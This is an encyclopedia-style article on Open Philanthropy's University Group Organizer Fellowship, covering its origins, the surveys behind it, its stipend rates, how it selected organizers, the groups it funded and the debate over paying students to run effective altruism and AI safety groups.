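# Open Philanthropy's University Group Organizer Fellowship

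## Why Open Philanthropy began funding student organizers

The University Group Organizer Fellowship was a grant programme of the foundation Open Philanthropy, which also called it the University Organizer Fellowship. From mid-2022 to July 2025, it paid people who ran university groups on effective altruism, AI safety and related subjects, and covered expenses such as food, posters and retreats.

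Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which researches charities, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana. It became independent in June 2017, according to GiveWell (2017), though Good Ventures continued to provide most of its money. On 18 November 2025 it renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving (2025) estimated that it had by then helped Tuna and Moskovitz give more than $4 billion to causes including malaria vaccines, housing policy, farm animals and AI.

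Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Many people in it are longtermists, who believe that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority of our time. They worry especially about catastrophes that could end or permanently damage civilization. One of their main concerns is AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing harm on that scale, though many people who work on AI safety have no interest in EA.

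A university group on these subjects is a student society that focuses more than most on its members' careers. An EA group's term usually centres on an introductory "fellowship", a free discussion course with set readings that is unrelated to the grant programme. Organizers also meet keen members one to one, point them towards jobs and internships, and get them to EA conferences. In 2024 the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a nonprofit that supports such groups, wanted each of ten groups at leading universities to put at least 50 students a year through the introductory course, send 15 to 20 members to conferences, and produce at least eight highly engaged people who act on EA principles. AI safety groups do much the same with readings on machine learning and AI policy.

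### CEA's programmes for focus universities

CEA funded university organizers before Open Philanthropy. It started with Community Building Grants. It later harshly criticized these grants, which ran for only a year at a time, and admitted that some grantees feared losing both their income and a meaningful career if they fell short of "certain opaque standards". In autumn 2021 it replaced the university grants with the Campus Specialist programme. Specialists were employed by CEA for at least two years to build a "Campus Centre" at one of a short list of "focus" universities. In the US, the starting salary for someone with no work experience was $66,900 to $80,000. Students could take paid internships alongside their degrees. CEA hoped to have at least a dozen centres by 2024, each with an office and full-time staff.

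CEA estimated that a very good specialist's work would be worth roughly $80 million. It assumed that the specialist would help about ten people a year into high-impact careers, and valued each career at $2 million a year for 40 years, discounted at 20% a year. CEA acknowledged that this estimate would be several times lower after accounting for people who would have entered such careers anyway. The result depends almost entirely on the $2 million, which is based on a rough estimate by 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity.

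CEA closed the specialist and internship programmes in 2022, less than a year after launching them. Its groups team had spent the year trying to serve established groups at focus universities, new university groups, and city and national groups all at once. Demand for basic services at the focus universities more than tripled, so the team kept hiring to keep up and had little time to experiment. CEA had set up weekly remote management calls after hearing that organizers wanted more management, but the calls worked less well than it had hoped. It also worried that seeming to "own" the field discouraged others from trying things.

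In January 2022 CEA asked some full-time organizers at Oxford, Cambridge and Stanford to rate the usefulness of 13 kinds of CEA support and 8 kinds of support from elsewhere, on a scale from 1 to 7. CEA's support averaged 4.2, and support from elsewhere averaged 5.1. The gap was narrower among earlier-stage organizers who had attended a CEA summit that month, with averages of 4.8 and 5.4.

CEA was fairly careful with these numbers. It had divided its own services into finer categories than other people's, which may have lowered its average, and it had designed some of its retreats for organizers who were less involved than those giving the ratings. A good service will also get a low average if a few people love it and the rest ignore it. The first sample must also have been small, since it covered full-time organizers at three universities. The scores seem better read as support for a decision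 that CEA had other reasons to make.

Organizers rated outside supporters, including Claire Zabel, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in this area. CEA thought Open Philanthropy had a comparative advantage in funding established groups, and it kept a mentoring programme for new ones. It presented the handover to Open Philanthropy as a change of funder that did not reflect any loss of faith in the work.

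### The 2020 survey

Much of that faith came from a survey Open Philanthropy ran between September and November 2020. Eli Rose, a program associate there, designed it with Zabel to learn what had brought promising people into longtermist work. Rose published the findings on groups in *Open Phil EA/LT Survey 2020* (2021). Open Philanthropy invited 242 people, and 217 answered for an honorarium of $200 each. It later estimated that the survey had probably taken them about three hours.

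Respondents rated how 34 organizations, bodies of writing and meeting places had affected their own "positive impact". Open Philanthropy converted the ratings into "impact points", giving 1 point for "slightly helped", 3 for "helped" and 10 for "helped a lot", with matching negative scores for things that had hindered. It then added up each influence's points across all respondents. In a weighted version, it first multiplied each person's ratings by a private guess at the altruistic value of that person's career. A "helped" from someone with a weight of 100 would therefore add 300 weighted points, more than the 200 from a "helped a lot" by someone with a weight of 20.

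Rose also used the free-text answers for individual groups. Of the 217 respondents, 155 had had some contact with a local group, and together they named 66 groups. The table gives shares of the points that went to groups of any kind, and its rows overlap.

| Groups | Share of unweighted points | Share of weighted points |
|---|---|---|
| Ten highest-scoring groups | 63% | 73% |
| All university groups | 64% | 76% |
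| Groups at a top-15 university | 56% | 61% |
| Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard | 44% | 53% |

University groups appear to have had most of the impact, and groups at four universities accounted for most of that share. The percentages may make this pattern look more reliable than it is, for several reasons.

The respondents were people whom Open Philanthropy or its advisers already knew and rated highly. A group whose graduates moved in the same circles as those advisers was more likely to appear in the data, which plausibly favoured Oxford, where CEA had offices. People from a similar circle assigned the career weights, which tended to be higher for those who had been around longer. Open Philanthropy pointed out that the four leading groups were much older than some of their rivals, which had started in 2016 or later and had had less time to produce potential respondents. A fair number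 of respondents had founded or run the groups they credited. Some of them said the group had changed them through the experience of running it, which is a real effect but differs from a group's effect on people who only attend.

The credit respondents gave local groups also depended on how they were asked. When they could name anything that had mattered in their lives, groups ranked first or tied for first among 34 influences, according to the weighted figures. When they worked from a printed list, groups ranked fourth or seventh. Rose checked a sample of 50 respondents in detail and found that about a fifth gave contradictory answers in the two exercises. Open Philanthropy recommended giving the different measures about equal weight and treating all of them with some suspicion.

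Rose acknowledged that the data came mainly from success stories and mostly concerned events between 2015 and 2018. Probably the largest gap is that the data can't show how many students came to a meeting and never returned, or were put off the ideas by the people presenting them. Groups also appeared less influential in Rethink Priorities' *EA Survey 2020*, an open survey of the EA community from the same year with roughly ten times as many respondents. In that survey, 25.6% of respondents named EA groups among the largest influences on their ability to do good, behind personal contacts (38.7%), the 80,000 Hours website (37.1%) and GiveWell (32.1%).

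In the post that launched the fellowship, Bergal and Zabel cited the foundation's research, in which EA groups received 6–7% of the credit that respondents gave to all EA and related sources. Student groups accounted for two thirds to three quarters of this, and therefore received about 4–5% of the total. That share is not trivial, since no single influence in the 2020 survey received more than 10% of the points. But the total excludes influences unconnected with EA, such as parents and temperament, and only about half of the answers to the open-ended question had any clear connection with EA.

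### What Open Philanthropy set up in 2022

Asya Bergal, Zabel's colleague, opened the fellowship to part-time and full-time organizers at any college or university in the world. It covered groups focused on AI safety, existential risk, rationality and forecasting as well as EA, including EA groups that cared mainly about present-day problems. It did not include mentorship or retreats, and Bergal and Zabel expected to refer organizers elsewhere for those, for instance to CEA's programme for new groups or to the Global Challenges Project, which ran events for students. Zabel conceded that Open Philanthropy had less staff time for groups than CEA had previously had, and might be slow or make damaging mistakes at first.

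Parts of this design don't fit well with the survey. The points were concentrated at four universities, but the new funding was open to any university. The survey had also covered mostly EA groups and only a handful devoted to a single topic such as AI safety, so it provided very little evidence about the kind of group Open Philanthropy now most wanted to try. Bergal replied that hardly anyone had tried single-topic groups, so there was a lot to learn from funding some.

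In a fuller argument for AI safety groups, Zabel said that most people then doing longtermist work had come to it through EA-style moral philosophy and, having put years of effort into that route, naturally found it compelling. Someone who came fresh to the evidence that transformative AI might be close would probably look for help by talking to the people most likely to care about AI, rather than by first recruiting people to a general philosophy of doing good. People also don't need much philosophy to think human extinction would be terrible, and Zabel noted how many fantasy and science fiction plots are about preventing it. Global health and farm animal welfare had long attracted valuable people who were not committed effective altruists, and AI safety might do the same. Groups also seemed strongest when their organizers knew and loved the subject, and some good organizers don't love EA.

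Bergal and Zabel acknowledged that this was a reasoned guess, and that the decision to fund organizers rested on another. Zabel saw large differences in results even between groups at top universities and inferred that the quality of the organizer mattered a lot. Zabel wanted the stipends to help make community building a career that talented people would choose over better-paid or more prestigious ones.

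Open Philanthropy launched the Century Fellowship alongside the organizer fellowship, giving people early in their careers at least $100,000 a year for two years. Three of the eight fellows in the first announced cohort had run EA groups. The Century Fellowship closed to applications in September 2023 because, according to Coefficient Giving's *The Century Fellowship*, the foundation had come to prefer grants that were shorter or tied to specific activities.

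### Later evidence on student groups

Open Philanthropy repeated its survey in 2023. It asked 329 people who were working, or seemed likely to work, on global catastrophic risks to name the four most important influences on their careers, without suggesting any. Bergal (2026) reported in *The case for AI safety capacity building work* that university groups were listed most often, by 82 people (25%), followed by 80,000 Hours (20%) and the main EA conferences (12%). Sixty per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organization that Bergal's team was funding.

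The 25% is a share of respondents, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier survey's 4–5%, which was a share of credit. If all 329 respondents named four influences, university groups made up about 6% of the 1,316 choices.

Respondents also knew that the survey came from a funder of many of these programmes, and Open Philanthropy had found some of them through organizations that recruit people into the field. Bergal flagged both problems. The dates matter more for judging the fellowship, because the answers mainly reflect events between 2020 and 2022 and the fellowship began in mid-2022. At best, the survey shows that student groups continued to matter until the fellowship began.

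Bergal's collection of career stories adds a little more evidence. Several involve the Harvard AI Safety Team, which the 2022 announcement had singled out as an exciting new effort. When Gabriel Wu, now at OpenAI, arrived at Harvard, seven to ten students were meeting weekly in a dining hall to talk about existential risk. He later directed the team that formed there. Adam Kaufman joined its reading group, met the researcher Buck Shlegeris at a retreat, and now works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Kaufman called the group "probably fairly counterfactual" for his career, meaning that his career would likely have gone differently without it. These accounts make it believable that a student with a vague worry meets people who take it seriously and push the student to apply for things. However, Bergal chose the stories by hand, and Harvard was already one of the four universities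 that dominated the 2020 results.

Bergal remarked that people now more often encounter AI safety directly, whereas before 2023 many more came to it through EA. This gives some support to Zabel's guess about AI safety groups, but public interest in AI grew rapidly over the same years, so it is hard to know how much of the shift student groups caused.

In December 2024, Open Philanthropy (2024) cited "more recent impact evaluation work" as a sign that organizing "really moves the needle" in getting graduates into jobs with altruistic impact. It didn't describe how the work was designed or give any figures, so readers have only the foundation's judgement to go on.

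In 2024, CEA's mentoring programme worked with 189 organizers in 34 countries, who rated their likelihood of recommending it at 9.1 on average. At a planning retreat for CEA's ten pilot universities, organizers' reported motivation rose from 7.2 to 8.4 out of 10. CEA could show from this that organizers liked the help, but not that their groups' members changed careers. CEA's review of 2025 reported that 25% more people had engaged with its programmes. When a reader asked in the comments whether CEA had considered measuring career changes, a newly hired evaluator there replied that this was a top priority and that the work was still at the learning stage.

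## What the fellowship paid, how it chose organizers and which groups it reached

Open Philanthropy originally quoted the fellowship's stipends as annual rates for full-time work and scaled them down for part-time organizers. This caused some confusion, since most grantees organized for 15 hours a week or less. One reader of the launch announcement doubted that most undergraduates could work 40 hours a week and asked what "full-time equivalent" meant. Bergal replied that undergraduates weren't expected to work that much and promised to make the terms clearer. By December 2024, Open Philanthropy was quoting hourly rates for part-time work.

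The table's last two columns give the pay for 150 hours, or 10 hours a week for a 15-week term. Open Philanthropy didn't say how many hours it counted as a full-time year, so the earlier sums are based on an assumed 2,000.

| Part-time organizer | Earlier rate (full-time year, pro-rated) | Later rate (per hour) | 150 hours, earlier rate | 150 hours, later rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US undergraduate | $45,000–80,000 | $21–27 | $3,375–6,000 | $3,150–4,050 |
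| Other US organizer | $60,000–95,000 | $25–32 | $4,500–7,125 | $3,750–4,800 |
| UK undergraduate | £31,800–47,800 | £15–19 | £2,385–3,585 | £2,250–2,850 |
| Other UK organizer | £35,800–55,900 | £18–23 | £2,685–4,193 | £2,700–3,450 |

For a US undergraduate, the bottom of the range barely changed, while the top fell by about a third. Assuming a shorter full-time year of 1,800 hours would raise the earlier range for the term to $3,750–6,667 and make the drop larger. The top UK rates fell by about a fifth.

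These are advertised ranges, so they don't show what a typical grantee received. Under the earlier terms, Open Philanthropy also varied the amount by role, track record, local cost of living and university. It later listed experience instead of track record and no longer listed university, which may partly explain why the ranges narrowed. Outside the US and UK, it set stipends mainly by local living costs.

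Full-time organizers fared better under the later terms, which gave them $5,500–7,000 a month in the US ($66,000–84,000 a year) and £4,000–5,000 a month in the UK (£48,000–60,000 a year). Open Philanthropy could add up to 25% for work that needed technical expertise, such as in AI, and more for experience. Even without these additions, the UK range was higher than the earlier £35,800–55,900 a year. The US range was close to the starting salary that CEA had offered its Campus Specialists.

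Full-time fellows in the US also received $10,000 a year for health insurance. The earlier figure of $14,050 included $4,050 to cover the tax on the stipend.

### Grants instead of wages

Fellows were neither employees nor contractors of Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy used the hourly rate and the hours an organizer expected to work to help set the size of a grant, which it generally paid as a lump sum. Fellows could spend up to 10% of the time the grant covered on learning, which comes to 15 hours in the example above. They could, for example, read papers on interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally, or practise writing by blogging about their group's subject. Introductory or low-quality material didn't count.

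This arrangement suited students, who could organize around their courses without a manager, but it gave the foundation little control once it had paid them. Zabel acknowledged in Open Philanthropy's announcement that the results of organizing are often hard to measure and that the team had limited capacity to check whether people were attempting valuable work. Choosing the right people at the start was therefore important.

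Money for group expenses was separate, and a group could apply for it without anyone taking a stipend. This funding commonly ranged from $2,000 to $40,000 a year under both the earlier and the later terms. In 2025, when the programme no longer accepted EA groups, Open Philanthropy's *University group funding* gave the common range as $2,000–10,000 and noted that some larger groups needed more.

### How an application worked

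Students and non-students could apply at any time of year, with or without a particular university in mind. Bergal encouraged anyone who organized for more than five hours a semester to consider applying. The fellowship's later terms required at least ten hours of organizing a semester for a stipend.

Applicants filled in a form about their background, the group they wanted to work on, the hours they planned to work and what they expected to do. A group seeking money for expenses also described its plans for the coming term and how it would spend the money. Leaders could request pay for helpers who worked less than 10 hours a week, so the helpers didn't have to apply separately. A group could have any number of paid organizers.

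*University Group Funding*, Open Philanthropy's 2025 application form, advised applicants to spend less than an hour on it because extra time was unlikely to affect the result. It asked for the number of "engaged members", roughly those who took part in a reading group or project or attended at least every two weeks. Applicants had to agree to read CEA's guidance on members' wellbeing. Those funded for an overnight event had to adopt a code of conduct covering sexual misconduct and tell participants whom to contact about problems.

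After an initial screen, Open Philanthropy might ask for written or video answers or invite the applicant to an interview. It aimed to decide within six weeks and could sometimes decide sooner if an applicant needed it. Groups that needed money within days for food or posters could go to CEA, which ran a rapid fund for common expenses. Open Philanthropy didn't pay for work that organizers had already done. It generally wouldn't reconsider a rejected applicant within three months unless something significant had changed.

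Each application had one primary evaluator. In August 2022 the evaluators were Bergal, Zabel, Rose, Bastian Stern and Kasey Shibayama. They often relied heavily on references and on advisers, who included other foundation staff and people at organizations they worked closely with. References were optional, but according to the 2025 form, providing them could improve the chances of funding and speed up the decision.

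This probably helped applicants who already knew people in the evaluators' circle. The foundation probably couldn't have avoided that entirely, since evaluators can learn little about someone's character from a short form. Bergal cared more about character than experience, and applicants didn't need to have run a group before.

### What Bergal looked for

Bergal set out four main criteria in Open Philanthropy's announcement. An organizer should:

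- be truth-seeking and open-minded;
- understand the group's subject well, or at least know where their understanding runs out;
- have enough social skill that people don't find them highly off-putting;
- genuinely care about the group.

"Truth-seeking" roughly means caring more about whether an idea is right than about winning people over to it. The social criterion was deliberately easy to meet, and Bergal stressed that it didn't require anyone to be extroverted or even especially friendly. Friendliness was on a secondary list of desirable qualities, along with conscientiousness, ambition, good judgement about what the group should do, taking ideas seriously and being sharp in conversation.

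Bergal added the criterion about caring after a reader objected that the original list could describe nice, hardworking philosophers who behaved no more ethically than anyone else. Bergal agreed that organizers should care about their group's objectives, but distinguished this from altruism, particularly for groups outside EA. Bergal assumed that applicants who failed this criterion would mainly be people interested only in the pay, and wanted the programme to try hard to screen them out.

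That aim was awkward for a programme that hoped to attract talented people partly by paying them well. Zabel was willing in principle to fund people motivated by money if their work was good, but thought that people who shared the foundation's goals were more likely to stay focused on the work and less likely to leave for a better offer. Zabel hoped that a larger team could limit the number of grants to people who only pretended to share those goals.

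Bergal suspected that other people in the field gave truth-seeking less weight relative to ambition. The argument for putting truth-seeking first is that ambition increases the effect of whatever an organizer does. If organizers understand AI risk poorly, the more energetic ones will give a garbled version of it to more students. Some students who might have gone on to do valuable work may then dismiss the subject. Bergal also thought organizers had an outsized effect on the wider community's culture because they represent it on campus.

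When a reader asked in 2022 whether existing organizers more needed truth-seeking or ambition, Bergal chose truth-seeking and said it didn't feel close. This was partly because Bergal thought university organizers already had plenty of ambition, after EA had recently pushed them hard towards it. Bergal did wish that organizers of local rationality groups, which practise clear thinking and good judgement, were more ambitious.

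Bergal thought groups would generally do better by having a small core of members who had a lot of serious discussions than by concentrating on attracting more people, though she thought outreach still deserved substantial time, especially at the start of the year. CEA's later targets for its pilot groups had a different emphasis, calling for large introductory courses. A group could do both by drawing its core members from a large course, but an organizer with 10 hours a week may well have to choose.

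Bergal was somewhat more relaxed about truth-seeking and understanding in three situations:

- **The group had other strong organizers.** At least one other core organizer did well on these criteria and was excited to have the applicant on board.
- **The job was mostly operational.** Someone who books rooms and doesn't deal with students has few chances to misrepresent anything.
- **The group was remote, geographically and culturally.** This could mean a country with few English speakers or with little existing work on the long-term future.

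Bergal gave three reasons for making an exception for remote groups. Fewer people there would have heard of the ideas, so simply introducing the ideas was worth more. A better organizer was less likely to appear in the next few years, and a weak one would have less influence on the wider community. The first two reasons are fairly convincing. The third is more about harm to the existing community than to local students, for whom a bad first group may be the only one they ever see.

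By August 2022, Open Philanthropy had offered funding to 47 of the 78 organizers it had evaluated directly, or 60%. The funder wanted high standards, but Bergal explained that most applicants so far had met the conditions. The rate reflects who applied as much as how high the bar was. The programme was only a few months old, so its first applicants may have been unusually committed or well connected.

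Bergal acknowledged that the bar could be wrong in either direction. Weak organizers might do less damage than feared, in which case the foundation should have funded more people and accepted some failures. Or the bar might already be too low, making groups less appealing to the most promising students and weakening the trust that helped people in the community work together. Settling this would require comparing how groups fared under organizers just above and just below the bar. An acceptance rate doesn't show that, and a funder is least likely to follow the groups whose organizers it rejected.

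### Which groups received money

Open Philanthropy recommended about $5,873,322 to members of the fellowship between 2022 and April 2024. That total leaves out roughly the last 15 months of the programme.

The foundation's list of places where it had supported groups has about 120 entries, about four fifths of them in Europe or North America. The list includes Oxford, Cambridge, Stanford and Harvard, large public universities such as Michigan and Texas, and small colleges such as Swarthmore. A dozen entries are Dutch institutions, including Delft University of Technology and The Hague University of Applied Sciences. The African entries are Cape Town, the University of Nigeria, Kwame Nkrumah in Ghana, Jomo Kenyatta in Kenya and Lupane State in Zimbabwe. In Asia, the foundation supported groups in Manila, Hanoi, Delhi, Taiwan, Singapore and Tokyo, and in South America, it supported groups at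 the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile and Brazil's Fundação Getulio Vargas.

At least six universities appear twice on the list under slightly different names, including Cambridge, Durham, Maastricht and Manchester. Some entries are city groups, such as Effective Altruism Munich, and others probably overlap, since the list includes both the Claremont Colleges and three of the individual colleges. The number of distinct places is probably closer to 110.

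Divided among 110 places, the total comes to about $53,000 each over nearly two years. At the later rates, that would pay for three US undergraduates working 10 hours a week in each academic year, and leave about $5,000 a year for food and rooms. The real amounts could be very uneven, since a full-time organizer at one university could have cost more than a dozen small groups elsewhere combined. Open Philanthropy published no breakdown by group, so it's impossible to tell whether the money was concentrated at the few universities that had dominated its 2020 survey or spread across the list.

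There is no breakdown of the funding by subject either. In *Upcoming changes to Open Philanthropy's university group funding*, Rose (2024) wrote that the "vast majority" of the fellowship's funding outside EA groups went to groups focused on AI safety. This suggests that groups on forecasting, biosecurity or rationality received little, even though the fellowship was open to them. Rose didn't give the share that went to EA groups, so AI safety groups could have received a small or large part of the total.

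AI Safety Groningen, in the Netherlands, is the only AI safety group named on the list. UBC AI Safety, at the University of British Columbia, also received a grant, but it began after the list was last updated. *Lessons learned from starting an AI safety university group*, by its founders Lucy and Josh, reports that most of their budget from the programme went on food. The dinners were fairly basic, at 10 to 13 Canadian dollars a head, but still unusual at a university where most clubs have very little money.

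The food may have been a good use of the money. The group received 58 applications for its first introductory course and accepted 32 people. Attendance held up better than at other AI safety groups the founders knew of. They weren't sure why, but suggested the free meals might be one reason. Justice, a doctoral student who ran a seven-week technical course for the group, thought food was probably the most important factor in keeping people coming.

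At the first and last sessions of the introductory course, the founders asked participants whether they intended to pursue a career reducing catastrophic risks from AI. The answers hardly differed, but only 22 people answered the first time and 16 the second, too few to reliably detect a moderate effect. The founders also knew of about seven former participants who were now working in AI safety, and guessed that the group had influenced some of those decisions. Josh had hoped that strong arguments alone would redirect many students who had given little thought to their careers, but he came to doubt this.

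Open Philanthropy supported some other AI safety groups, but it is unclear whether they were part of the fellowship. In *Lessons from a year of university AI safety field building*, Yixiong and Parv thanked the foundation for supporting their Georgia Tech group, the AI Safety Initiative, which received over 160 applications for its introductory course in 2024–25. They didn't say which programme provided the support. Georgia Tech is on the fellowship's list, but the entry could refer to a different group there.

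The foundation also funded student groups through organizations with their own staff. Good Ventures' *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* records a grant of $1,170,000 in October 2024 for the operating costs of two groups, Harvard's AI Safety Student Team and MIT AI Alignment. That is about a fifth of the $5.9 million the fellowship had recommended by April 2024, and MIT isn't on the fellowship's list. A year earlier, according to Good Ventures' *Arcadia Impact*, the London nonprofit Arcadia Impact received £318,410 for a coworking space and for EA and AI safety groups at Imperial, King's, UCL and the London School of Economics. All four universities are also on the fellowship's list, so some campuses probably had money from both. Open Philanthropy therefore spent more on student groups than the fellowship's total, and the difference is particularly large for AI safety groups.

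## The dispute over paying students to run groups

Most student clubs rely on volunteers, and the fellowship's stipends drew objections from donors, journalists and some of the organizers who received them.

### Whether pay improved the work

Bergal encouraged people to apply even if they would have organized for free. Bergal thought funding generally led people to do better work. Funding would also show other students that the foundation valued organizing and that they could do it without huge sacrifices, so more of them might consider it.

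In the launch post by Bergal and Zabel, Zabel was "pretty confident" that raising an organizer's pay from $20 to $35 an hour would be cost-effective if it made a group 5 percentage points more likely to be very strong instead of middling, leaving aside risks such as bad publicity. A middling group might have less than half as many strong members as a very strong one. Zabel described the estimates behind this judgement as rough and partly sensitive, and the foundation didn't publish them.

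To see what the test implies, assume a group has one paid organizer who works 15 hours a week for 30 weeks, or 450 hours a year. (These hours and the totals based on them are illustrative and don't come from Open Philanthropy.) The extra $15 an hour costs $6,750 a year. If that raise increases the chance of a very strong group by 5 percentage points, it takes 20 such raises, on average, to get one additional very strong group, at a total cost of $135,000.

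CEA's estimate for its campus specialists implied that a high-impact career was worth roughly $8 million. At that value, the raise would pay for itself even if only one in 50 of the additional strong groups produced one extra high-impact career. But both the valuation and the 5 percentage points were largely guesses. Zabel knew that groups varied a lot, but that variation doesn't show how much a raise would change any of them. Zabel called the raise an experiment worth trying for a few years.

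Zabel was also comparing two levels of pay, whereas many critics asked whether to pay at all. Paying a former volunteer $24 an hour, the middle of the later US undergraduate range, would cost $10,800 for 450 hours. With the same 5-point gain, each additional very strong group would cost $216,000.

A former president of Columbia University's EA group doubted that paying organizers had much benefit. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing* (2023), he called his pay "outrageous" and wrote that it hadn't made him take the role more seriously. He suspected the same was true of other organizers.

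An organizer at another university replied that pay had made a large difference. Before the grant, organizing had felt like a distraction from more important things, and the organizer felt guilty about the time it took. Afterwards the organizer at least doubled the hours, met deadlines more reliably and felt responsible for running the group well. Xander Davies, a co-founder of the Harvard AI Safety Team, made a similar point to the student journalists Scott and Wall-Feng. They write in *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* that he considered his fellowship grant "an hourly wage", since he had quit previous jobs to develop the group.

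These accounts are compatible, because a stipend frees up time for a student who would otherwise be earning money elsewhere and probably does much less for one who wouldn't. Groups can also function without stipends. One at the University of Waterloo in Canada paid nobody, spent its grant money on things like catering and prizes, and ran an AI governance hackathon.

### Motives and beliefs

A donor who had studied at Columbia argued in a reply to Dave that the more a club pays above the normal rate for a campus job, the more its top positions attract people who mainly want the money. Companies face this problem too, but they can evaluate employees and remove those who aren't doing the job. Student clubs mostly lack such checks, so the donor thought excess money would corrupt them.

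Zabel had shared this worry when the fellowship launched, fearing that an organizer might subtly use a group for another purpose. But low pay also has selection effects. Zabel had heard many stories of promising people who lost motivation after a modest offer, some of whom chose paths that seemed less valuable to the foundation.

Another commenter told the donor that, as far as they knew, Columbia's group didn't pay its leaders salaries. Organizers who worked enough hours applied individually to an outside funder and interviewed. Nobody advertised the positions on a noticeboard, so a student who only wanted money would have to get heavily involved in the club, hear about the fellowship and win a grant. The commenter thought this was possible but unlikely, and agreed that very large payments weren't ideal.

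Open Philanthropy's screening answers part of the objection, since it had turned down about 40% of the first organizers it evaluated. But screening only affects who gets the money, and the donor was also worried about what people do once they have it, when a lump-sum grant gave the foundation little control over them. CEA, which offered some stipends of its own, held back part of each one until the end of the semester so that it could check the work, according to a reply to Dave from Jessica McCurdy, who led CEA's university groups team. Open Philanthropy could presumably have done the same.

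Pay might also change what sincere organizers believe. George Rosenfeld made this argument in *Free-spending EA might be a big problem for optics and epistemics* (2022), a few months before the fellowship launched. Rosenfeld imagined a first-year student who reads a book about EA and discovers that organizations will pay for the student's time and flights in return for building a longtermist group. That student would have little incentive to look hard for flaws in longtermism. Rosenfeld had spoken to several organizers who weren't convinced by longtermism but pursued the funding anyway.

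A commenter on Dave's post thought the effect could be gradual and unconscious. Promoting a view for money while doubting it is uncomfortable, and one way to end the discomfort is to stop doubting. The commenter added that stipends are only worth paying if financial incentives matter, so funders should expect those incentives to influence organizers' thinking too.

Open Philanthropy tried to select for truth-seeking, and it funded EA groups that cared mainly about present-day problems, so in principle nobody had to profess longtermism to get a stipend. But some students evidently thought that funders expected it. One former organizer was "quite certain" they could get money from CEA by falsely claiming to prioritize AI safety.

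Dave's story is weaker evidence against stipends than it may appear, because the free travel and social approval came before any pay for leading the group. He came home from a retreat as a "self-proclaimed longtermist" after days among confident people who rewarded agreement, and he became president only afterwards. Someone who wanted to prevent experiences like his would probably start with the retreats.

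### How stipends looked to other people

By April 2022, Rosenfeld was answering objections to EA's spending more often than objections to its ideas. Some of the complaints about spending came from committed group members. Rosenfeld still thought most of the spending was probably worthwhile, but feared it looked self-serving and would drive away people who might otherwise join.

Several commenters replied that frugality drives people away too. evhub had at first taken EA's reluctance to spend money on student groups and on pay as a sign that people weren't serious about their ideals. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, agreed that frugality had been a hard-to-fake signal of altruism, but thought it had also filtered out people with dependants or from low-income backgrounds. Ben West, who had hiring experience, more often heard candidates ask why an important job didn't pay far above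 the market rate than why it paid so much. Those candidates were already considering a job in the field, so their reactions are a poor guide to how a first-year student chooses between clubs.

Dave thought being paid to run a club was weird, because everyone else volunteered. He was sure the campus newspaper would attack the group if it learned how much he earned. A commenter who described how British student unions work said they would think much less of EA if they went to a freshers' fair and found out about the pay.

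The organizer whose hours had doubled disagreed that paid clubs were so strange, saying that some environmental science clubs and larger Christian groups at their university paid students or interns. A commenter from Haverford College, a small US college, could recall only one paid "club", an environmental committee whose leaders earned $9–10 an hour. Rose later concluded that part-time pay for undergraduate organizers was "fairly unusual" among groups in other fields.

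The fellowship also paid well by campus standards. Its earlier pay range for US undergraduates works out to $22.50–40 an hour, assuming a full-time year of 2,000 hours. The Haverford commenter guessed that other universities might pay students $15 an hour or more.

Some people thought the pay was higher than it was. One commenter treated the full-time annual range as pay for 15 hours a week and calculated that British undergraduates got about £50 an hour. Another commenter pointed out that part-time stipends were pro-rated. The actual rate was about £16–24 an hour.

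In July 2023, Nitasha Tiku reported in the Washington Post that undergraduate leaders received "as much as $80,000 a year", plus up to $100,000 for group expenses. The Anchorage Daily News also ran the article, as *How elite schools like Stanford became fixated on the AI apocalypse* (2023). In a comment on Lizka's forum post *Washington Post article about EA university groups* (2023), Open Philanthropy's Aaron Gertler replied that $80,000 was what a student might get for taking a gap year to organize full-time in an expensive city. Gertler added that most grants were much smaller and that nearly all groups had budgets far below $100,000. Gertler's example of a typical group spent about $7,500 a year, including $2,800 on food and $3,000 on a retreat.

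Even at the top rate, 450 hours of organizing would have earned a student $18,000. Scott and Wall-Feng reported that Open Philanthropy had recommended $3.1 million for 116 fellows in autumn 2022, an average of about $26,700 each. Some fellows were probably working full-time or also receiving money for group expenses. The average supports Gertler's correction but is still high by the standards of student clubs.

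### Students who needed the money

Dave believed that most EA organizers came from wealthy backgrounds and would have organized anyway. He suggested limiting stipends to people in financial need, or cutting the pay to about $15 an hour if stipends proved somewhat useful.

Some organizers did need the money. Weronika, commenting on CEA's December 2024 notice about the funding changes, recalled worrying that having to take a job to cover living costs would leave no time to start a group. Weronika called a part-time grant from Open Philanthropy "a game changer", especially for the group's only organizer.

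Another organizer guessed that few applicants were in serious financial difficulty. A third commenter replied that serious difficulty was too high a bar, because it is normal for students to have jobs. The commenter cited press reports that 56% of full-time UK undergraduates had paid work, averaging 14.5 hours a week, and that 43% of full-time US students worked. Most fellows organized for 15 hours a week or less, so a student could easily have had to choose between organizing and a typical job.

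Jason, a commenter on Rose's announcement, proposed keeping stipends for organizers in need and capping them at the usual student wage at each university. In the US, a funder could check whether applicants received need-based financial aid or were giving up a paid student job. He argued that organizing helped people get competitive jobs in EA, and that reserving it for students who could afford to volunteer would exclude some of the best candidates.

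McCurdy sympathized with need-based funding but found need "pretty hard to track", so CEA made its own stipends opt-in, which meant organizers had to ask for them. McCurdy had worked several part-time jobs at college and valued being able to organize for pay instead. An opt-in system works well if everyone declines money they don't need, as McCurdy did in the last semester.

Jason's tests would have been harder to use across the many countries the fellowship covered. Paying everyone a campus-level wage would have been simpler. It would have let students replace an ordinary job with organizing and given people who mainly wanted money less reason to apply.

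### The end of undergraduate stipends

Open Philanthropy stopped offering stipends to undergraduates who applied after 31 December 2024, whatever their group's subject. It honoured earlier applications, generally until the end of the academic year. CEA, which was taking over the funding of EA groups, didn't offer part-time stipends at that point either, though it was considering them.

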